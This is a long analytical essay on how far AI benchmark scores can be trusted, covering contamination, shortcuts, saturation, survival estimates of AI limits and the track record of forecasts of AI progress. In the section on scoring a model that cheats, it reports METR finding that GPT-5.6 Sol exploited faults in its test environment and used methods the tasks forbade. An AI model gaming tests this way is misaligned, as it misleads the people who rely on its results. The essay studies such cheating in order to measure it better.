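### Contamination, shortcuts and tuning

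Contamination is hard to rule out because developers rarely publish their training data. One way to look for it is to ask a model for something it could hardly know unless it had seen the test. In 2023, Chunyuan Deng and colleagues tried this with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. They hid one of a question's wrong options and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the exact wording 57% of the time. Some wrong options are guessable, especially short ones, but guessing alone seems unlikely to explain 57%. We still can't tell from this how much of GPT-4's MMLU score came from memory, since a model may have seen a question and also know the subject.

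Another check is to compare an old test with a new one of the same kind. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better in 2025. The older problems had had more time to get into training data, which could explain the models' drop. But with only two editions to compare, the models might just have found the 2025 topics harder.

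Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping test questions secret under strict access controls, or replacing them every month. If leaked questions were the main reason scores reach the ceiling, scores on secret tests should take longer to get there. Akhtar and colleagues found little sign of this among 60 benchmarks, but only four were private, too few to settle the matter. Secrecy can also be incomplete. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI helped fund the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of them.

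A test made of unsolved problems has no answers to leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The test also needs no answer key, but translating a conjecture into Lean can introduce errors. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the 68 and warns that mistakes may remain. A mistranslated conjecture could be much easier than the real one, or impossible to settle.

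A shortcut is a cue that lets a model get the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure, as when the ImageNet classifiers relied on objects being in their usual places. To look for shortcuts, a tester can remove information the model should need, such as the passage in a reading test, and see whether the model still scores above chance. The tester can also change details that shouldn't matter and see whether the score drops.

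Developers can also tune a model to a test without using the test's questions, for example by training it on many similar ones. The best check is a new test of the same ability in another format. When OpenAI trained a classifier on CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labels, the ImageNet score rose by almost 10%, but the average on seven other datasets did not.

### How to score a model that cheats

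Some models now raise their scores by breaking the rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

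| Attempts with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting them as successes falsely raises the figure, unless the test is meant to measure whether the model can pass by any means. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

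METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That is a sensible way to judge the model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

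To deal with cheating, testers have to read the records of what a model did as well as its final answers, and publish the score under each scoring rule. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a single run in one harness doesn't give a fixed rate of cheating. In mathematics, a proof checker is a partial remedy, and Epoch uses one for FrontierMath Erdős that is designed to withstand attempts to cheat.

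### A checklist applied to one score

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 35% on Tier 4 before Epoch's correction and 72.5% after it. The figures are second-hand, but they are good practice for checking whether a test measures what it claims to.

| Check | GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Are the questions and answers sound? | Not in the first version: 19 of 50 had errors |
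| Is the budget large enough? | Epoch allows up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem and forces an answer after 660,000; a larger budget might help |
| Does the harness hold the model back? | It can run Python, but each run lasts at most 30 seconds and saves nothing for the next |
| Could answers have leaked? | Most problems are private, but OpenAI has access to some of FrontierMath |
| Could the model score without solving the problem? | It submits an answer without a proof, so a good guess counts |
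| How much could chance matter? | A lot, with so few problems |

The first check changes the score most. Two Tier 4 problems are public and Epoch leaves them out of its scores, so the old set probably had 48 scored problems and the new one has 41. A score of 35% on the old set means 17 right answers. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 7 problems that Epoch later removed, its score without them would be 17 out of 41, or 41%. If it had also failed all 12 problems that Epoch corrected, and then got every one right in the new version, its score would be 29 out of 41, or 71%.

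So the correction alone could account for a rise to 71%, but only if every changed problem had counted against the model. The reported 72.5% is slightly higher still. It isn't even a possible score for a single run on 41 problems, since 29 right answers make 70.7% and 30 make 73.2%. It is exactly 29 out of 40, so one problem may have gone unscored. Some of the rise probably came from running the model again, with different luck or different settings. For a score of 71% on 41 problems, the standard error is

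$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{41}} \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 percentage points. To separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the new run, one would need GPT-5.5's old and new answers to each problem.

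## How long earlier limits lasted

A model that fails a sound test has a real limit, at least for now. The simplest way to guess how long that limit will last is to see how long similar limits lasted. Forecasters call these past cases a reference class. If 40 of 100 comparable limits ended within two years, a reasonable first guess is that a new one has a 40% chance of ending within two years. Forecasters can then raise or lower that guess for whatever is special about the case.

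A reference class of earlier limits needs a rule for which cases count, and a start date and an end point for each case. The rule has to pick cases without looking at how they turned out, which excludes a rule like "benchmarks that AI solved surprisingly fast". The end point should be an event anyone can date, such as the first score of 90%. Cases that haven't ended must stay in the count, because leaving them out makes limits look shorter-lived than they are.

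### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues chose the 60 benchmarks in their saturation study mostly by rule. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. From these, they kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and an up-to-date leaderboard. They also drew on widely cited papers and added benchmarks, such as multilingual ones, to fill gaps. The final benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

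They define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level observed. Their index uses the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the differences among the top five models' scores are small enough to be noise, and close to 0 when the scores are far apart. The researchers count a benchmark as highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 were. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard questions from specialists, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22.

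The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index works. The index leaves out how close scores are to the ceiling, so the count includes LiveBench, where the top models were bunched at about 79%. The index also calculates the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. MATH-500's 500 questions are therefore treated as about 22. With all 500, the standard error would drop from 3.4 points to 0.7, and the index from 0.92 to about 0.14, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

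Age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those over five, though that trend alone was not statistically significant. The effect of question count is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with free answers, and heavily cited ones were no more saturated than others once the researchers allowed for age. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but they were younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

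The study found 57% of benchmarks unsaturated in their first two years and 45% after five. These figures probably overstate how safe a benchmark is once it gets through its first two years. The study required an up-to-date leaderboard, which probably excluded old benchmarks that developers had dropped because models had solved them. The oldest benchmarks also faced much weaker models in their first years. Following each benchmark from its launch would give a better estimate of how long benchmarks stay unsaturated.

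### A survival estimate from six benchmarks

These are six of the benchmarks that people cite most often in arguments about AI's limits:

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Later score | Reached 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | Over 90% (2025) | December 2023 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 99.2% (2025) | September 2024 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 48.4% (February 2026) | Unfinished |
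| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 84.6% (February 2026) | Unfinished |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | September 2026 |

The scores for MATH come from Akhtar and colleagues, and the later one is for the 500-problem subset. Google's Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach 90% on MMLU, and OpenAI's o1 was the first to reach it on MATH. Krakauer fitted a curve to the best MMLU scores and found that it levels off at 94%, so 90% is close to the practical ceiling for that test. Google announced the two scores from February 2026 for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives both FrontierMath scores, the second on the corrected problems.

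ARC Prize reported two scores for ARC-AGI-3. The higher one matters here because the claimed limit is that no AI system can reach 90%.

The usual way to handle unfinished cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each time $t_i$ when a limit falls, one counts the limits that fell, $d_i$, and those still under observation just before, $n_i$. The estimated share still standing at time $t$ is

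$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

An unfinished case counts in $n_i$ up to the date of its last known score and then drops out, without counting as a fall. In calendar months from launch, the six benchmarks give:

| Months | What happened | Under observation | Share still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ARC-AGI-3 fell | 6 | 83% |
| 11 | ARC-AGI-2 dropped out unfinished | 5 | 83% |
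| 13 | Humanity's Last Exam dropped out unfinished | 4 | 83% |
| 14 | FrontierMath Tier 4 fell | 3 | 56% |
| 39 | MMLU fell | 2 | 28% |
| 42 | MATH fell | 1 | 0% |

The 0% at the end only means that the last benchmark under observation was beaten. Other limits could still last longer than 42 months.

AI systems overcame four limits in a total of 125 months of observation, or 10.4 years, which is a rate of 0.38 per year. If that rate were constant and applied to new limits, $e^{-0.38}$, or 68%, would still stand after one year and 46% after two. Leaving out the limits that had not been overcome when observation ended would lower the one-year figure to 62%. Because only four limits were overcome, the 95% interval for the one-year figure is wide, from about 37% to 90%.

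The rate at which benchmarks fall may also have risen. It was 0.30 per year for the two older benchmarks and 0.55 for the four newer ones, but two falls in each group are far too few to establish a difference. Comparing only the benchmarks that have fallen would badly exaggerate any increase, because any benchmark launched in 2025 that has already fallen must have lasted less than three years.

Newer models may already have overcome the two remaining limits. Zvi, in *AI #197*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of a widely used index. Both came out after the models in the table. The estimate is still usable because it covers each benchmark only up to its last known score.

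### Marcus's questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Named predictions and published failures are another reference class. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected simple prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly. One prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus concluded that such systems could not follow who did what to whom, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. In August 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published similar failures by GPT-3.

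The blogger Scott Alexander reran many of these prompts on a later version of GPT-3 in June 2022 (*My Bet*, Astral Codex Ten). Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. It gave the correct number of trophies but failed to say that keys left in a pub would still be there. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, Alexander gave it 4.5 points. By his marking, 22% to 44% of the GPT-2 failures remained after 29 months, and 25% of the GPT-3 failures remained after 22 months.

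Some of that improvement may have come from chance. Marcus had noted that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one trial to the next, and a model like that will get some of its earlier failures right on a second run even if it hasn't improved. The prompts were also an unfair sample, because Marcus and Davis had tried theirs on a game powered by GPT-3 and thrown out those it answered sensibly. Even so, GPT-3 succeeded on 71 of the 157 they kept, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. We therefore can't use these tests to estimate how often GPT-3 failed in general, but they do show that particular failures often disappeared within about two years.

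Alexander and Marcus disagreed less than their exchange suggests, since both expected new failures to be easy to find. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many errors in physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he agreed that they would. He predicted only that the next model would correct the old failures.

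### Alexander's bet on composed scenes

Alexander bet money on a similar claim about pictures. In June 2022, image generators often drew everything in a prompt but combined the parts wrongly, for example by putting the requested lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Combining parts as instructed is called compositionality. Alexander expected such problems to disappear within "a few months of future research". A reader named Vitor thought a real solution would be "AI-complete", or as hard as building a machine with full human intelligence.

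They bet $100 on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, with a woman carrying a raven on her shoulder and the raven holding a key. A model would get ten tries at each prompt, and Alexander would win if it produced at least one entirely correct picture for three of the five by June 2025. That was a fairly low bar, since a model that gets a scene right one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

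Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) records most of these results:

| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Edwin Chen's evaluators |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 | A LessWrong user |
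| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

Alexander declared victory after three months, based on the September 2022 result. He withdrew the claim when professional evaluators at Surge AI, Chen's data-labelling company, accepted only one of the five scenes. Chen (2024) ruled against him again in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Judges still disagreed about Imagen 3, which scored four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. By June 2025, GPT-4o had got all five right on the first try, and the bet's official judge, the writer Gwern, agreed that Alexander had won.

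The limit, as the bet stated it, lasted between 19 and 36 months. That was longer than the "a few months" Alexander predicted, and assuming GPT-4o lacked human-level intelligence, Vitor was wrong that overcoming the limit would require it. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% for a win in 2023, but the answer was no.

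In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that models had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar examples. Marcus then asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times. Alexander had also found a failure, on a prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, reading a newspaper with a given headline, and carrying a basketball and a raven with a key.

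Memorised prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a new scene, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The results are consistent with a limit on how many unusual details a model could combine, and that limit rose between 2022 and 2025 but did not disappear. Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

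### Self-driving cars

Confident predictions of success have failed too, most famously about self-driving cars. In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024.

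Anyone who concluded that driverless cars would never arrive was also wrong. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service to the public in part of the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. But in early 2026 no company sold a car that could drive unsupervised wherever a person can, so this broader limit still held more than five years after Waymo's service opened.

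The required success rate explains much of the delay. Solving 90% of problems nearly saturates the MATH benchmark, but a car would be unusable if it handled only 90% of junctions safely. American roads see about one death per 80 million miles driven. A company whose cars had killed nobody would need about 240 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was lower than this, since $-\ln(0.05) \approx 3$ and $3 \times 80 = 240$. Rare situations on the road also take a long time to find, and mistakes in them can kill people.

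The survival rate of limits on benchmarks shouldn't be applied to tasks where rare failures do serious harm. Those tasks need their own reference class, which would include some long delays. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997, even though losing a chess game does almost no harm. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was also premature.

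### Why the record is a biased sample

Benchmarks last a short time partly because of where their designers place them. A test that every model passes is useless for comparing models, and so is one that every model will fail for twenty years. Designers therefore aim just beyond what current models can do. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a statistical model of 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks shows benchmark difficulty rising over time along with the models' capability. It predicts a score from a model's capability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$:

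$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

A score rises from 10% to 90% when $\alpha(C - D)$ goes from about $-2.2$ to $2.2$, so capability has to rise by $4.4/\alpha$. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At this rate, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about $8/\alpha$ years, which is two years if $\alpha = 4$ and four years if $\alpha = 2$. A benchmark has a large $\alpha$ when its tasks are all about equally hard.

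The formula also shows why a score near zero is a poor guide to how long a limit will last. Current models can score 0% on a benchmark that is slightly too hard for them or on one far beyond them. Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on those benchmarks yet. For example, ARC-AGI-3's launch score was 0.5%, but a system passed 90% within six months.

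Developers also choose which failures to work on, and famous ones are obvious targets. Krakauer points out that designers build benchmarks with current models in mind and laboratories then optimise for those benchmarks, a loop that ordinary intelligence testing doesn't have. Limits that are famous and easy to test and score may therefore be overcome sooner than obscure ones. A weakness in an uncommon legal procedure, for example, may last much longer because nobody is trying to fix it. The survival estimate above has this bias because all six of its benchmarks are famous.

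People are also more likely to remember a model doing something an expert said was impossible than a limit lasting another year, because the first comes with a date, a demonstration and often a quotation. Missed promises, such as Musk's robotaxis, can become famous too, but modest forecasts that turn out roughly right rarely do. A collection of memorable cases will therefore contain too many forecasts that were far too pessimistic or far too optimistic, and the mix will depend on who collected them.

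The remedy is to choose the cases before their outcomes are known and keep checking all of them. For example, someone could list 50 tasks that the best models fail today, including dull ones that laboratories don't publicize, and retest them every six months with fresh examples. The list could include Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027, but "easy to find" would first have to be defined by a number, such as at least ten failures in an hour of trying.

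## How well forecasters predicted the gains

We can use numerical forecasts of AI progress published in advance to check how far to trust the judgement that people use to adjust a survival rate. These forecasts also test premise 2 of the argument from recent progress, that informed people expected many failures to last.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on four benchmarks. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, had to predict the best score any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest used adversarial CIFAR-10, which has small pictures altered to fool classifiers, and Something Something v2, which has short videos of people handling objects. These were the first year's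 results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and both the MATH and the MMLU results fell far into the tails. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score even 20% on MATH.

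The forecasters don't seem to have been unusually bad. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than they did, and he thinks most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. Models' 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought this might explain his miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH.

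The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH only because Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7%, so their forecast would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. Accuracy reached 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th, so neither result should have surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again greatly underestimated MMLU accuracy. Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he expected, and most of them happened, though he had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data too. In his second-year review he concluded that experts forecast better when they write down numbers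 than when they talk casually. This is plausible, but he had only two outcomes as evidence, and experts who volunteer forecasts may be better at forecasting than other experts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts. Over four months they made, debated and revised their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

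Four of those questions concerned AI's performance on tests. One used QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
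|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So a strong general record didn't make someone good at forecasting AI. Short-term accuracy in this tournament also wasn't associated with any particular view of long-term risk.

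Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The groups therefore probably did not underestimate AI progress because they expect too little of new technology in general.

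Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, but predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

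### The 2025 survey

Forecasters knew about the earlier surprises by the end of 2024, when AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, asked people to predict eight indicators for the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mostly through social media and a newsletter. The respondents were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

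Epoch AI reviewed the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project and published the results with a check on the respondents' confidence. Some respondents had given 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Level given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
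| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the main national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

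On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts. The eighth indicator was OpenAI's rating of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% probability to a rise in the cyber rating, 30% to a rise in the weapons rating and 65% to a rise in the autonomy rating. Epoch AI counts all three rises as having happened. AI Digest had earlier planned to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its categories during the year.

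The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021, though some were too high and others too low. Some of the errors had little to do with judging AI. On Cybench, the survey listed the best score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue question used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting total was about $6.4 billion, so even respondents who expected revenue to triple from that level would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

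Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained why scores on SWE-bench Verified stayed below the forecast, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 makes this explanation more likely, because it found faulty test code in roughly 82 of the 500 problems. These faults must have made high scores harder to reach. If all 82 problems had been impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, below the forecast of 88%, but some must have been passable, since models had between them solved 87% of the 500 problems at least once.

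The close forecast on FrontierMath was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, which was already above the median forecast of people who had answered by then. People who answered afterwards forecast scores about 10% too high. The overall median of 40% combined the first group's low forecasts with the second group's high ones.

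### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If they forecast ranges, about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain the outcome. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. None did, but a calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions fail about 40% of the time, so we would need many more of McLau's forecasts to judge his calibration.

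Calibration isn't sufficient for a good forecast. Someone who gives every new benchmark the same chance of falling within a year, taken from the historical average, may be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell easy benchmarks from hard ones. Scoring rules therefore reward both calibration and the ability to discriminate. A common one, the Brier score, charges $(1-q)^2$ if an event to which the forecaster gave probability $q$ happens, and $q^2$ if it doesn't. A person who really believes the probability is $p$ expects to pay

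$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$, so nobody gains by exaggerating or hedging. For Olympiad gold, the experts' 8.6% would cost 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% would cost 0.95, while a shrug of 50% would have cost only 0.25.

In the 2025 survey, respondents' 80% intervals for the five benchmarks contained the outcome 81% of the time (557 of 684). That is almost exactly the expected share, though Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review and may not have recounted those intervals. Respondents were overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of their intervals contained the outcome. When judging a claim about what AI cannot do, this kind of overconfidence can matter more than a poor central guess, because someone who expects a score of 13% but thinks a score of 50% has a fair chance will prepare for both.

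### Scenarios and long-range models

Forecasters have also tried to predict the whole course of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. The scenario contains enough numerical predictions to check against events. The AI Futures Project expresses the result as the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario allows 12 months for a step that takes 16, progress is running at 75% of the predicted pace.

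The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 predicted. The forecasters expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon of coding tasks grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a central run of the forecasters' model, or 66% when compared with the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

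The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. It averages within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, with about 75% as the working figure. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier grade, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had gone badly. By its own account, the AI Futures Project was furthest off on how much the public would care about AI, as were respondents to the 2025 survey. It had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that. Still, many people had considered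 the scenario far-fetched, and progress at 75% of its pace is faster than most forecasts implied. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their own forecasts earlier again.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a report, known as Bio Anchors, whose forecast many researchers now consider too slow. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing and calculated when there would be enough. Her median estimate was in the 2050s.

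Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later data. Cotra was about right on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while later estimates put the factor at 3.0. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243, so this assumption alone produces a 65-fold error.

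Cotra's main source was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 result on ImageNet had halved about every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress in her forecast because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. Her argument was reasonable, but later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by then AlexNet's result was easy to match. Cotra had said that she had studied this part of the model least.

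Unlike the benchmark forecasts, Cotra's 2050s date hasn't been proved wrong yet. Astral Codex Ten judges it implausible mainly because most current forecasts are earlier, but those could also be wrong. Cotra's growth rates have already proved wrong, which is better evidence against her date than other people's forecasts are.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

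A gain that experts had expected to take five years seems to have taken weeks, but the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. The forecasting question also counts the best score on a set of problems that changes over time. With so few problems, some model will eventually get a lucky set, and forecasters should have allowed for that. The experts probably underestimated progress, but by less than the dates suggest.

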